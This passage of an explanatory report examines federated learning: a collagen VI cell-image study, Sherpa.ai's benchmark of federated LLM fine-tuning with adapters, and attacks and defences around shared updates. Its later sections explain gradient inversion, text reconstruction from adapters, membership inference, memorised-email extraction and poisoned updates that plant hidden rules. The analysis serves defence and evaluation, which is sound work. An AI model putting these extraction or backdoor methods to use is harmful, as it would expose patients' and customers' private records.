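Brull and colleagues identify robustness as the main benefit for the NIH. The model's parameters changed substantially during federated training, but its pattern of right and wrong answers stayed very similar. The modest claim of robustness fits the difference of fewer than two images better than the abstract's statement that federated learning "substantially improves" diagnosis.

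UCL gained more, above all in recognising healthy controls, which its own model had often misclassified as patients. The composition of the data largely explains this. The researchers put all of a person's images in either the training set or the test set. UCL's seven control images come from one woman, and the test set held only four UCL images, so all seven must have gone into training. Every healthy control in the test therefore came from the NIH. UCL's model was trained on healthy cells from one person, then tested on healthy cells from other people, imaged with another institution's microscopes.

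The federated model had trained on the NIH's controls, so it was bound to do better here. Four UCL test images are too few to show whether it would also do better on new UCL patients. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) warns that federation can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. Separate scores for each site would help detect them, but the NIH-UCL study gives only combined scores.

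### Plans for more sites

Brull and colleagues want to add other groups that study these diseases, and mention France, Italy and Japan. They also hope to collect more images at each site, standardise how laboratories take them, and combine the images with MRI scans, clinical records and genetic data.

Neither the researchers nor Sherpa.ai appears to have published results from a third site. Brull and colleagues also presented a conference poster under the same title, with the same F1 of 0.82 from the same two institutions. At a workshop in January 2026, experts on neuromuscular disease discussed federated learning as a promising way round limits on data sharing, according to ENMC's *Optimizing collaborative models in Neuromuscular Diseases*. In June, Carsten Bönnemann, an NIH researcher and a senior author of the collagen study, co-organised a workshop on collagen VI. The participants listed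 in ENMC's *Collagen VI fundamental insights and preclinical innovations* include researchers from France, Italy and Japan.

Another co-organiser was Cecilia Jiménez-Mallebrera, who worked on the Barcelona model. Her group has continued with images from its own hospital, and Institut de Recerca Sant Joan de Déu's *The use of artificial intelligence improves the diagnosis* reports that the group obtained highly accurate classifiers from limited data. Barcelona would be an obvious third node, since its 2019 study used 276 images, almost nine times as many as UCL contributed. However, that study labelled the images only as patient or control, so the group would first have to sort the patients by mutation type.

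## Fine-tuning language models across five simulated institutions

In the collagen study, most of the network had already learned its visual features, and the hospitals' images trained only a small classifier on top. Sherpa.ai's May 2026 benchmark takes the same approach with large language models, which are thousands of times bigger. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* examines whether five institutions can jointly adapt one to medical exam questions or financial news, and how much accuracy they lose by not pooling their data.

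Language models have learned mostly from public text, and *FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts that good public text may run out within a few years. Hospitals and banks hold a great deal of text that no model has been trained on, such as patient histories and letters from customers. Sherpa.ai's researchers expect the next big improvement to come from this text, though their experiments use only public data.

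### Sending an adapter in place of the model

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on labelled examples of a narrower task. Each example pairs a prompt with the correct completion, and training makes the model more likely to produce that completion.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. Ordinary federated averaging would send the whole model to each of five nodes and back in every round, a total of about 160 GB. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids this by freezing the original model and training a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. Each node downloads the original model once, then sends and receives only adapters.

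The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Sherpa.ai used r = 32 and α = 21. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of this class, the counts are:

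- W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 frozen parameters
- B and A together: 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 trained parameters, or 1.6% as many

However, every row of the correction must be a mixture of the same 32 rows. This is usually enough to adapt a model already trained on the language. The share of parameters trained is even smaller across a whole model, because the rank can be lower. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 41.9 million parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 0.5%.

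QLoRA trains the same two matrices but stores the frozen model in compressed form, typically with 4 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. This saves memory on each node but does not reduce traffic, because the adapter is the same size.

IA3 learns one multiplier for each output (or input) of selected layers, scaling existing signals up or down instead of adding matrices. For the matrix above, it trains 4,096 numbers, 64 times fewer than LoRA, so training can change the model less.

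Averaging the two factors of LoRA adapters, B and A, separately introduces a small error, because the product of the averages differs from the average of the products. Suppose one node returns B = 1 and A = 3, and another returns B = 3 and A = 1. Each node's correction, B × A, is 3, but averaging the Bs and the As separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. Sherpa.ai applied FedAvg to the adapter parameters, which implies that it averaged the factors separately. The error seems harmless in practice. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pub2FedIE*, compared averaging the products with averaging the factors, and all the averaging rules they tried scored within 0.27 points of one another.

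### The design and the scores

The benchmark uses four public tests. MedQA contains questions from professional medical exams, with the English ones taken from the US licensing exam, and MedMCQA contains over 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In both, the model has to give the letter of the right answer. FPB (Financial PhraseBank) contains 4,840 sentences from financial news, and FiQA-SA contains headlines and microblog posts. For the two financial tests, the model has to classify the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative.

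Sherpa.ai's researchers fine-tuned nine open models of roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Two are medical specialists, II-Medical-8B-1706 and FineMedLM-o1, and were evaluated only on the medical tests. Combining the models and tests with three kinds of adapter gave 96 comparisons. In each, the researchers divided the training data among five nodes and ran four rounds of FedAvg, with one pass over the local data per round. The centralised and single-site models were also trained for four passes over their data. Everything ran on one machine with four graphics processors, using one random seed.

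| Test | Model, with LoRA | Single-site | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | II-Medical-8B-1706 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.714 |
| MedMCQA | II-Medical-8B-1706 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.742 |
| MedMCQA | FineMedLM-o1 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.527 |
| FPB | Qwen3-8B | 0.691 | 0.872 | 0.863 |
| FiQA-SA | gemma-2-9b-it | 0.702 | 0.906 | 0.923 |

The single-site column shows the average of five separately trained models. Federated training beat that average in all 96 comparisons, by a mean of 14 percentage points. It trailed centralised training by a mean of slightly less than one point, but beat it in 27 comparisons.

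Those 27 wins suggest that the scores are noisy. Centralised training uses all the nodes' data, so federated training should rarely beat it except by luck, or because the fixed training settings happened to suit it better. Thirteen of the wins are on FiQA-SA, where the scores are consistent with a test set of just 234 items. On a test set that size, gemma-2-9b-it's lead in the table is four items. MedQA has 1,273 test questions, so each score is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, and the 2.6-point gap between II-Medical's centralised and federated versions is 33 questions. Runs with a second and third random seed would have shown how much the scores vary by chance.

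FineMedLM-o1 is the clearest failure. Its federated LoRA version scored 12 points lower than the centralised one on MedMCQA, although its QLoRA version, trained on the same five nodes, reached 0.642. A general weakness of federated learning would probably have affected QLoRA too, so a single bad run seems more likely. A copying error is also possible, because the model's federated LoRA and IA3 scores are both exactly 0.527.

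The single-site baseline could have been stronger. On FiQA-SA, Qwen3-4B trained at one site scores 0.655 with LoRA but 0.854 with IA3, presumably because IA3 has too few parameters to overfit one site's data as much. Federated LoRA reaches 0.885, so an institution would gain 23 points over single-site LoRA by joining the federation, but only 3 over single-site IA3. The gain over the best single-site result is larger on the other benchmarks. On FPB, the best single-site result by any model and method is 0.746 and the best federated one is 0.863. On MedMCQA, the figures are 0.593 and 0.742.

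### What the adapters cost

The choice of adapter changes the costs much more than the accuracy, as the figures for Qwen3-8B show:

| Adapter | Traffic per round | Memory per node | Federated MedQA | Federated FPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.51 GB | 28.7 GB | 0.683 | 0.863 |
| QLoRA | 1.51 GB | 20.7 GB | 0.669 | 0.863 |
| IA3 | 0.018 GB | 28.5 GB | 0.629 | 0.809 |

The traffic covers five nodes in both directions, so with LoRA each node sends about 0.15 GB per round. Four rounds transfer 6 GB in total, which any hospital's connection can carry. IA3 cuts this by a factor of more than 80, but across all the models its accuracy is about 4 points lower than LoRA's on MedQA and 7 points lower on FPB. That looks like a poor trade-off for a handful of institutions with ordinary broadband, though it would make more sense for phones.

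Memory is more likely to be the obstacle, because it determines which graphics card each node needs. QLoRA helps by saving 8 GB, though it lowered the MedQA score by about 2 points. It did not lower the FPB score. Sherpa.ai's researchers present these results as a contribution to "Green AI", but they report only traffic and memory, not energy use. They calculated the traffic from the size of the adapters, since no data crossed a real network.

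### Uneven answer letters

The researchers wanted the five nodes to hold different kinds of data, as real institutions do. They used a Dirichlet split, a standard procedure that draws random shares of each label for each node. The concentration parameter controls how uneven the shares are. In the financial tests the labels are sentiments, so one node might hold mostly bad news, which is at least plausible for a real firm.

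For the medical tests, the labels are the answer letters, so one node received more questions whose correct answer was A and another received more whose answer was C. The letters have nothing to do with medicine, and a node could remove this imbalance by shuffling its answer options. Real hospitals differ in their patients, the diseases they see and how their doctors write. The procedure did not account for these differences, so no simulated hospital had, for example, many cardiology cases and few children's cases.

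The split also puts single-site training at an artificial disadvantage. A model trained mostly on questions whose right answer is C learns to favour C when it is unsure, so it scores lower on a shared test with the usual mix of answer letters. Averaging five models with different biases cancels much of this effect. Federated training beat single-site training by 8 points on MedQA and 15 on MedMCQA, but some of that lead probably comes from the split and would not carry over to real hospitals.

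Like Sherpa.ai, *Just Talk Once* (2026) splits data this way. It divides a general-knowledge test among five clients by answer choice and describes the result as a realistic setting.

### Did the tuning help at all?

Sherpa.ai's researchers did not score the models before tuning them. Their tables compare three ways of fine-tuning and leave out the option of doing none. Other published scores give a rough idea:

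| Model and test | Untuned, elsewhere | Centralised LoRA | Federated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B-1706, MedQA | 88.6% | 74.0% | 71.4% |
| II-Medical-8B-1706, MedMCQA | 74.4% | 76.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 81.4% | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 66.5% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 62.6% | 65.6% | 65.1% |

The first four untuned scores come from Intelligent Internet's model card, *II-Medical-8B-1706*, and the last comes from Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, which uses a different sample of 2,000 questions. "Untuned" here means before Sherpa.ai's tuning, since Intelligent Internet had already made II-Medical by training Qwen3-8B further for medicine.

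On MedQA, the best model in the benchmark scored 17 points lower after federated tuning than its developer, Intelligent Internet, reports for the original model. The likely reason is the difference in answer format. Intelligent Internet trained the model with answers of up to 12,288 tokens (words or pieces of words) and advises users to ask it to reason step by step. Sherpa.ai's researchers trained it to reply with a single letter and limited the whole input to 512 tokens. Reasoning helps with MedQA's long patient cases, so a model that has to answer at once does worse. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable, and tuning may well have improved the models' instant answers. But a hospital could let the model reason, and on this evidence it would get better answers on MedQA from the original model.

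The results on MedMCQA are more favourable. Its questions mostly ask for a single fact, its training set is far larger, and Qwen3-8B gained about 5 points from federated tuning despite the shorter answers. Llama 3.1 8B also gained 2.5 points on MedQA relative to Vals AI's figure, but its single-site LoRA version scored only 57.9%, below the untuned model. If the different question samples are comparable, tuning on one skewed fifth of the data made the model worse. However, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a lowest MedQA score of 67.5% among 14 untuned models. Llama 3.1 8B was one of them, so it did better there than after any of Sherpa.ai's tuning.

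II-Medical is also an odd choice for a study of unseen data. The card for its predecessor, Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B*, lists 183,000 training examples generated from MedMCQA and 10,000 from MedQA, and the newer version also draws on both sources. The developer removed material that overlapped with the evaluation sets but did not filter out the training questions, so the model had probably already been trained on most of the data the five nodes were supposed to keep private.

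### FlowerTune and more realistic data

Gao and colleagues built an earlier and broader benchmark at Flower Labs, a company that makes federated-learning software. They fine-tuned 26 models in four fields, with 20 simulated nodes for medicine and 50 for finance. They sampled a fifth of the nodes in each of 15 rounds, and each node held roughly the same amount of data.

FlowerTune's medical test is harder in one respect, because its models were trained on flashcards and then tested on MedQA and MedMCQA, while Sherpa.ai's models were trained on each test's own training questions. This helps to explain why Gemma 2 9B, the best medical model in FlowerTune, scored 57.3% on MedQA and 54.5% on MedMCQA, compared with 66.5% and 69.1% in Sherpa.ai's federated LoRA runs. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 17.8% on MedMCQA in FlowerTune, below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often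 failed to answer in the required form.

FlowerTune tested four averaging rules on the server and found that they gave nearly the same results, with average scores between 22.7% and 25.0% in medicine and between 65.4% and 68.3% in finance. The choice of base model mattered far more. Among the 13 models already trained to follow instructions, the medical average ranged from 10.8% to 62.3%.

Other benchmarks use divisions that already exist in the data. *FedLLM-Bench* (2024) splits conversations and instructions by the real users who wrote them, with between 38 and 747 nodes per dataset. *POPri* (2025) introduces a collection of politicians' speeches and abstracts of biology papers, and uses only those published after the tested model's training cutoff. This avoids the overlap that affects II-Medical, although the texts are still public.

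Clinical notes from different institutions come closest to Sherpa.ai's intended use. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to find medical problems, drugs, tests and treatments in such notes. The researchers held all the data themselves, but the differences between the sites were real. They measured F1, as in the collagen study, and counted an answer as correct only if it marked exactly the right words. On intensive-care notes, the untuned model scored 0.345, the federated one 0.850 and one trained on pooled notes 0.856. On notes from Yale's hospitals, which were not used in training, the federated model scored 0.730 and the untuned model 0.397, though the Yale sample covered only four patients.

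Li and colleagues' single-site figures are less useful to a hospital deciding whether to join. They average the scores of models trained at each site, so a hospital's score includes models that had never seen its notes. Cao and colleagues made a fairer comparison in November 2026, using three of the same sources. They tested each site's own adapter and the averaged adapter on that site's notes. After 30 training steps per site, averaging added 3.6 points with one base model and 4.1 with another. After 120 steps, it added 0.2 points with the first and lowered the score by 0.7 with the second. The effect also varied by site. In one setting with 60 steps, scores rose 11 points on the intensive-care notes and fell 1.5 on those of a Texas physicians' group.

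A site that can train for longer may therefore see little improvement on its own notes from federating. Its stronger reason to join is that the shared model performs better on notes from elsewhere. In Li and colleagues' three-site test, the federated model scored 0.852 on notes from an outside source, compared with an average of 0.756 for the single-site models.

Cao and colleagues also found that training the adapter on public biomedical texts before sending it to the sites could replace some of the private data. With 30 steps of private training, this added 14.8 points for one model and 18.7 for the other, several times the gain from averaging. By 480 steps the advantage had shrunk to about one point. The case for private data is thus strongest when the sites have plenty of labelled examples and the resources to train on them, since public text provides much of the gain when examples are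 few.

### Against the best general models

Sherpa.ai's best federated score on MedQA, 71.4%, is far below what general models achieve without special training. The top model on Vals AI's leaderboard scored 96.5%, and Vals AI stopped running the test in April 2026 because almost every new model scored above 95%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, the best results were 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA. Sherpa.ai's best federated model scored 74.2% on MedMCQA.

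High exam marks overstate what these models could do in a clinic. When Nananukul and Kejriwal asked the questions without answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with medical training fell furthest. The strongest models could also reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer options alone, which suggests that those questions were in their training data. They did about as well on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization doesn't explain most of their lead. The same doubts apply to Sherpa.ai's scores on these tests.

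A hospital may still be unable to use the best model. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a system running on the hospital's own machines is often the only kind that complies with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Small models with downloadable weights can run on those machines and cost much less per query. Li and colleagues needed about 14 GB of graphics memory to train their 8-billion-parameter model and about 7 GB to run it, so a high-end consumer card can do both.

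Tuning teaches a model the conventions of a particular job, which general ability does not supply. Without tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.834 on one of Li and colleagues' sets of notes when approximate matches counted, but only 0.602 when it had to mark exactly the same words as the human annotators. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.866 by the strict standard. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would probably do better, but no general model can predict exactly which words a given hospital's coders will count as part of a diagnosis. A bank likewise has its own categories for suspicious payments. For such tasks, a small model trained on the institution's own labels can beat a much larger one.

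For general medical knowledge, the main alternative to federated tuning is a better untuned model that fits on the same machines. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 82.9% on Vals AI's version of MedQA, higher than any of the tuned models in Sherpa.ai's benchmark, and a hospital can download it without joining a federation. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so the nodes have to train again whenever they switch to a newer one. Retraining can be quick. With 30 steps per site, Cao and colleagues trained all three sites' adapters for a 9-billion-parameter model in 11 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor.

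## What shared model updates can reveal, and the defences

In Sherpa.ai's language-model benchmark, the nodes exchanged adapters without sharing their text. But each node calculated its adapter from that text, so anyone who receives an adapter can try to recover the text from it. Sherpa.ai's own papers, including *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, acknowledge this risk.

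An attacker may recover anything from a complete record to nothing useful, depending mostly on how many records went into the update and what kind of model the nodes are training.

### Recovering a record by division

The simplest case is a linear model with two inputs:

prediction = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each input counts, and b is a constant called the bias. Suppose a hospital trains this model on a single patient with 3 previous admissions and 5 prescribed medicines, so the record is (3, 5). The error signal is the rate at which the loss changes as the prediction changes, and here it is 0.2. Each weight's gradient is the error signal times that weight's input, and the bias's gradient is the error signal alone:

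- w₁: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6
- w₂: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- b: 0.2

The hospital sends these three numbers. The server divides the first two by the third and gets 3 and 5, the patient's record. This works for any number of inputs unless the error signal is exactly zero. Sending new parameters instead of gradients makes little difference after a single step, because a server that knows the old parameters and the step size can calculate the gradients from the change.

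Division no longer recovers a patient's record when the gradients of two patients are added together. If the hospital adds a patient with the record (6, 2) and an error signal of 0.1, the summed gradients are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.3. Division then returns (4, 4), a blend of the two records that matches neither. The server has three numbers from which to find six unknowns (four inputs and two error signals), so many pairs of patients would fit.

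An update reveals less when the node takes several local training steps before sending it. The server receives only the total change in the parameters, and the node calculates its second and later gradients at parameter values it never shares. An attacker therefore has to guess the data and simulate the whole local training run. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, give averaging over many samples and steps as a reason why horizontal updates usually reveal less than the messages in vertical federated learning, which relate to particular customers.

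In a deep network, the input passes through many layers that mix and transform it, so simple division rarely returns the original. Attackers search for it instead, a method called gradient inversion that dates from 2019. To recover an image, the attacker starts with random pixels, calculates the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the gradient the node sent. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the search looks for the x that minimises

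d(g(x), g\*)

where g(x) is the gradient of the guess, g\* is the real one and d measures the distance between them.

### Attacks on images

Early demonstrations of gradient inversion produced recognisable photographs, but mostly from small or simplified networks. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on modern networks. The attacker was a server that followed the training rules but tried to reconstruct what it could. The conditions were generous to the attacker, since each update came from one training step on a single image whose label it already knew.

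Of five modern image classifiers at ordinary resolution, only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and that was coarse shapes and colours. When the researchers added a second image to the batch, the reconstruction became almost entirely noise. Its similarity to the original fell from 0.39 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical. Three object-detection networks also resisted reconstruction during normal training.

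The failures had two causes. For some networks, a step towards the real image matched the gradient no better than a random step, so the search had no guidance. For others, the search could move towards the real image, but many different images seemed to fit the gradient about equally well.

This is good evidence that the famous reconstructions overstate the danger for large modern networks, but it is less reassuring for hospitals. One version of an older network, ResNet-18, leaked even with 16 small images in the batch, while another version that differed only in the order of a few operations resisted the attack. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical-imaging systems, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable, and they exclude such systems from their conclusion. They also exclude attackers who have trained a second model on similar images to fill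 in the gaps, which can make the attack considerably stronger. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated-learning software, so they have an interest in the answer.

The same study improved the attack by using information that nodes often send without much thought. Many networks keep running averages of their internal signals, and share them along with the weights. Typically, each new average is 90% the old value and 10% the value from the node's latest batch. Suppose the server sent out an average of 2.0 and got back 2.3. The batch's own value must have been

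10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0

This gives the attacker an exact property that the reconstructed images must have, provided the node took only one step.

Timing matters too. *CENSOR* (2025) evaluated five image attacks and found the threat mostly in the first few passes over the training data.

Tables of patient data are closer to the worked example than photographs are. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national data protection authority concluded that the model's weights could expose one provider's patient information to the other, and the project went no further. Valadi and colleagues tested only images, so they cannot say whether the authority was too cautious.

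### Attacks on text

Text is in one way easier to recover than images, whose pixels can take any shade. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test the candidates one at a time. DAGER, an attack from 2024, checks whether each token's numerical representation could be a component of the gradient in the model's first layer. According to *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026), DAGER recovers batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly.

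DAGER's check fails once the batch has as many tokens as the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. For a width of 4,096, eight texts of 512 tokens are enough. A participant who sees only the combined update of all the nodes normally faces far more tokens than that. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports that existing attacks did not recover a single exact sentence under such conditions. Its own method recovered exact sentences by subtracting the contribution of each one it found, which exposed others. Another attack, *SOMP* (2026), improves most on earlier ones when texts are long and batches are large. Large batches still make attacks harder, but less so than two years ago.

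Sending only a LoRA adapter can still reveal training data. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack that uses the adapter's gradients to recover the average of the word vectors at a given position across the batch, much like the blend (4, 4) above. The attack then searches the vocabulary for the words closest to that average. Blended words are easier to separate than blended patients because only a limited set of vectors are words, while almost any numbers could describe a patient.

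### Membership, and what the finished model remembers

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, without recovering its content as reconstruction does. Membership can be just as sensitive as content. For example, if everyone in a dataset has the same disease, knowing that a person's record is in it reveals their diagnosis. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) describes the federated version, in which a server tries to distinguish an adapter trained with a certain record from one trained without it.

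*LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested 15 such attacks on language models with LoRA adapters, in ordinary rather than federated training. The paper highlights a score of 0.775, which means the attack would rank a record from the training data above one from outside it 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning makes these attacks easier because the original model is often public, so an attacker can compare it with the tuned one. If the tuned model assigns a text a much higher probability than the original does, the text was probably in the tuning data. Fine-tuning datasets also tend to be small and valuable, as *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) points out.

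A language model can also repeat parts of its training text. This happens with centralised training too, but a federation gives every participant a copy of each intermediate model. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* They trained models on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, across four nodes for 60 rounds. One node, acting as the attacker, gave the shared model the first 80% of an email from another node's data and had the model write the rest.

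With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the completion was nearly exact for 0.4% of emails in the first ten rounds and 1.5% in the last ten. Larger models generally leaked more. These percentages are small, few attackers already have four fifths of the document they want, and some email endings are easy to guess. But each example appeared in training only once, and repetition usually increases memorisation. Guo and colleagues also found that the attacker could extract more by comparing the shared models from consecutive rounds and favouring the words whose probability had just risen. An outsider with only the final model cannot make this comparison.

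Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, report much higher figures. They fine-tuned models on Chinese legal documents, using LoRA, five nodes and ten rounds of FedAvg. The attacking node used the 50 tokens before each name, address or birthday in its own files as a prompt, and had the shared model continue each of the 71,006 prompts 15 times. Depending on the model, the attack produced between 20% and 31% of the 8,870 personal details that another node held and the attacker lacked. With about 3 million prompts and some extra tuning, it reached 56.6%.

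Most of this is probably not leakage from the federation. Hu and colleagues ran the same attack on two of the models before any federated training. The untuned Baichuan2 model produced 2,566 of the victim's details and the tuned one produced 2,568, with 2,161 in common. Tuning therefore added 407 details and lost 405, about what one would expect from running a partly random procedure twice. With the older Qwen model, tuning added 682 and lost 518, so a real effect is more plausible there. Replacing the labelled personal details with asterisks before training barely helped, reducing the number recovered from 2,034 to 2,017.

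The researchers suggest that the original models had already been trained on these public documents. To rule this out, they tuned two models whose earlier training had not included Chinese legal texts, and recovered 23% and 26% after one round. That is their best evidence of real leakage, but the main results include no scores for these two models before tuning, and a model that generates plausible names and birthdays a million times will match some real ones by chance. The attacker would also struggle to use the results, because only about one query in 500 produced a new detail from the victim's data, and nothing marked it as real.

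### Hiding the updates with masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides each node's update from the server. Each pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose nodes A, B and C have the updates 5, 2 and 8. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 63. If the first node in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it, the server receives 62, 25 and −72. These add up to 15, the same total as the original updates, because the random numbers cancel.

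| Node | What it calculates | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 40 + 17 | 62 |
| B | 2 − 40 + 63 | 25 |
| C | 8 − 17 − 63 | −72 |
| Total | 5 + 2 + 8 | 15 |

The server adds 62, 25 and −72 and gets the true total, 15, because the masks cancel: each is added once and subtracted once. The individual messages reveal nothing about the updates if the masks are random enough. For federated averaging, each node first multiplies its parameters by its number of records. If a node drops out halfway, its masks no longer cancel, so practical systems also need a way to remove them.

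With two nodes, the method still hides each node's update from the server, but not from the other node. If A's update is 5 and the total is 7, A can subtract 5 and learn that B sent 2. The collaboration between the NIH and University College London had only two members, so it had this problem. Better cryptography would not solve it, because both members need the total to continue training, and each can subtract its own update from it. In a federation of three, any two members who share their updates with each other can work out the third's.

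Adding more nodes helps, but attacks on combined text updates show that the total still contains information about the records behind it. Secure aggregation also does not stop a finished model from revealing an email it has memorised, since every participant receives that model in readable form.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a released result, however they attack it. Let x and y be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

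P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. In the basic version δ is zero; a small positive δ permits a slight excess over the limit. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If a result had a 10% chance without your record, including it could raise the chance to at most 16.5%, so someone who sees that result learns little about whether you were in the data. With ε = 4, the factor is about 55, so the guarantee is much weaker.

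The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. The amount depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the result. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size equal to the sensitivity divided by ε.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues measured the cost in a small experiment. They split about 15,000 records of Californian house prices among five nodes and trained a linear model with two inputs. They estimated the sensitivity at about 0.008. R² is the share of the variation in prices that the model explains:

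| ε | Typical noise | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.04 |

At ε = 0.8 the protection barely reduced accuracy, but at 0.2 it made the model useless. Halving ε doubles the noise and roughly quadruples the squared error that the noise adds, so accuracy can fall quickly. The experiment was far simpler than training a hospital's image model. The researchers also estimated the sensitivity from sampled datasets instead of deriving a worst case, so the privacy guarantee depends on how good that estimate is.

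Training usually takes many rounds, and each one uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values add up, so 60 rounds at 0.5 come to 30, which protects nobody. Training on a random sample of the records in each round reduces the cost, because any given person is probably not in the sample. For a sample of m records out of n, the effective value is

ε′ = ln(1 + (m / n) · (e^ε − 1))

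With a random tenth of the records, 0.5 becomes 0.063, and 60 rounds come to about 3.8. More refined rules can give lower totals.

The guarantee also applies only to the unit its designers define as a record. If one patient contributes 15 images and the system protects each image with ε = 0.5, the limit for the patient is 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, which is very weak. Protecting individuals does not hide facts about a whole dataset, such as a bank's overall fraud rate, which a competitor might want to know.

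A trusted server can add the noise once, after averaging. If the nodes don't trust the server, each can add its own noise before sending its update, but the total noise is then larger for the same guarantee. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company Visa, combines the two kinds of protection. It divides the server's job among three organisations, each of which receives only random-looking fragments of the data. The three calculate the model update together and add noise before they release it, so none of them can see the inputs or the update without noise unless two collude.

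The loss in model quality can be greater for language models. Guo and colleagues tried differential privacy and two other defences in their email experiment, and all three reduced leakage somewhat but also made the model worse.

### Homomorphic encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The nodes encrypt their updates, the server adds the encrypted values, and the nodes decrypt the total. The result is much the same as with secure aggregation, including the weakness with two participants, but the calculations are slower and the messages larger. If all the nodes share one decryption key, a server that colludes with a single node can read every node's update.

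Trusted hardware is an isolated area of a processor that encrypts its memory to keep even the machine's owner from reading it. The server averages the updates there, and the nodes can check remotely that it is running the agreed program. This is faster than calculating on encrypted numbers, but the nodes must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such areas.

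Neither method limits what the released model reveals about a patient. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues criticised FATE, a rival framework, for this limitation. At the time, FATE offered secure computation but no differential privacy.

### Poisoned updates

A participant can also attack the model itself by sending a false update that damages it or plants a hidden rule, such as approving any payment with a certain reference. A hospital with mislabelled data can do similar damage by accident. The server cannot inspect the training data to find the cause, because the data never leaves the node.

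Suppose five nodes send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 21 for the same parameter. The average is 5, far from what four of them sent. A server that takes the median gets 1.0 and can identify the node that sent 21. Robust rules like this have a drawback when data differs between nodes. A specialist centre with unusual patients may look like an attacker, and the server may ignore cases that the other nodes lack.

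If the nodes use ordinary secure aggregation, which hides every node's update, the server sees only the total, 25, and cannot calculate a median or identify the dishonest node. Nodes can attach cryptographic proofs that their values lie within an agreed range, which would rule out the 21 but not an attack that uses values within the range.

A method presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 illustrates the conflict. *New federated learning algorithm enables private, robust, and fast AI development*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), describes the work by the institute's researchers. When a server samples only three of ten nodes in a round, two malicious nodes can dominate the result. The new algorithm stores the latest gradient from every node and combines the three fresh gradients with the other seven it has stored, so the attackers account for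 only two of the ten. But the server has to receive and keep individual gradients, which secure aggregation prevents. This gives a curious server more to work with, despite the word "private" in the headline.

### What Sherpa.ai offers and what it has tested

Sherpa.ai advertises most of these defences. *Privacy-Preserving Platform*, an undated company page that mentions a 2021 award, lists differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, the family of methods behind Visa's three-server design. It also lists robust aggregation rules against poisoned updates. The page describes differential privacy as producing an irreversible output that avoids leakage. This is an overstatement, because the protection depends on ε, and the page gives no value for it. The page also does not explain how the platform combines robust rules with encryption that hides the updates.

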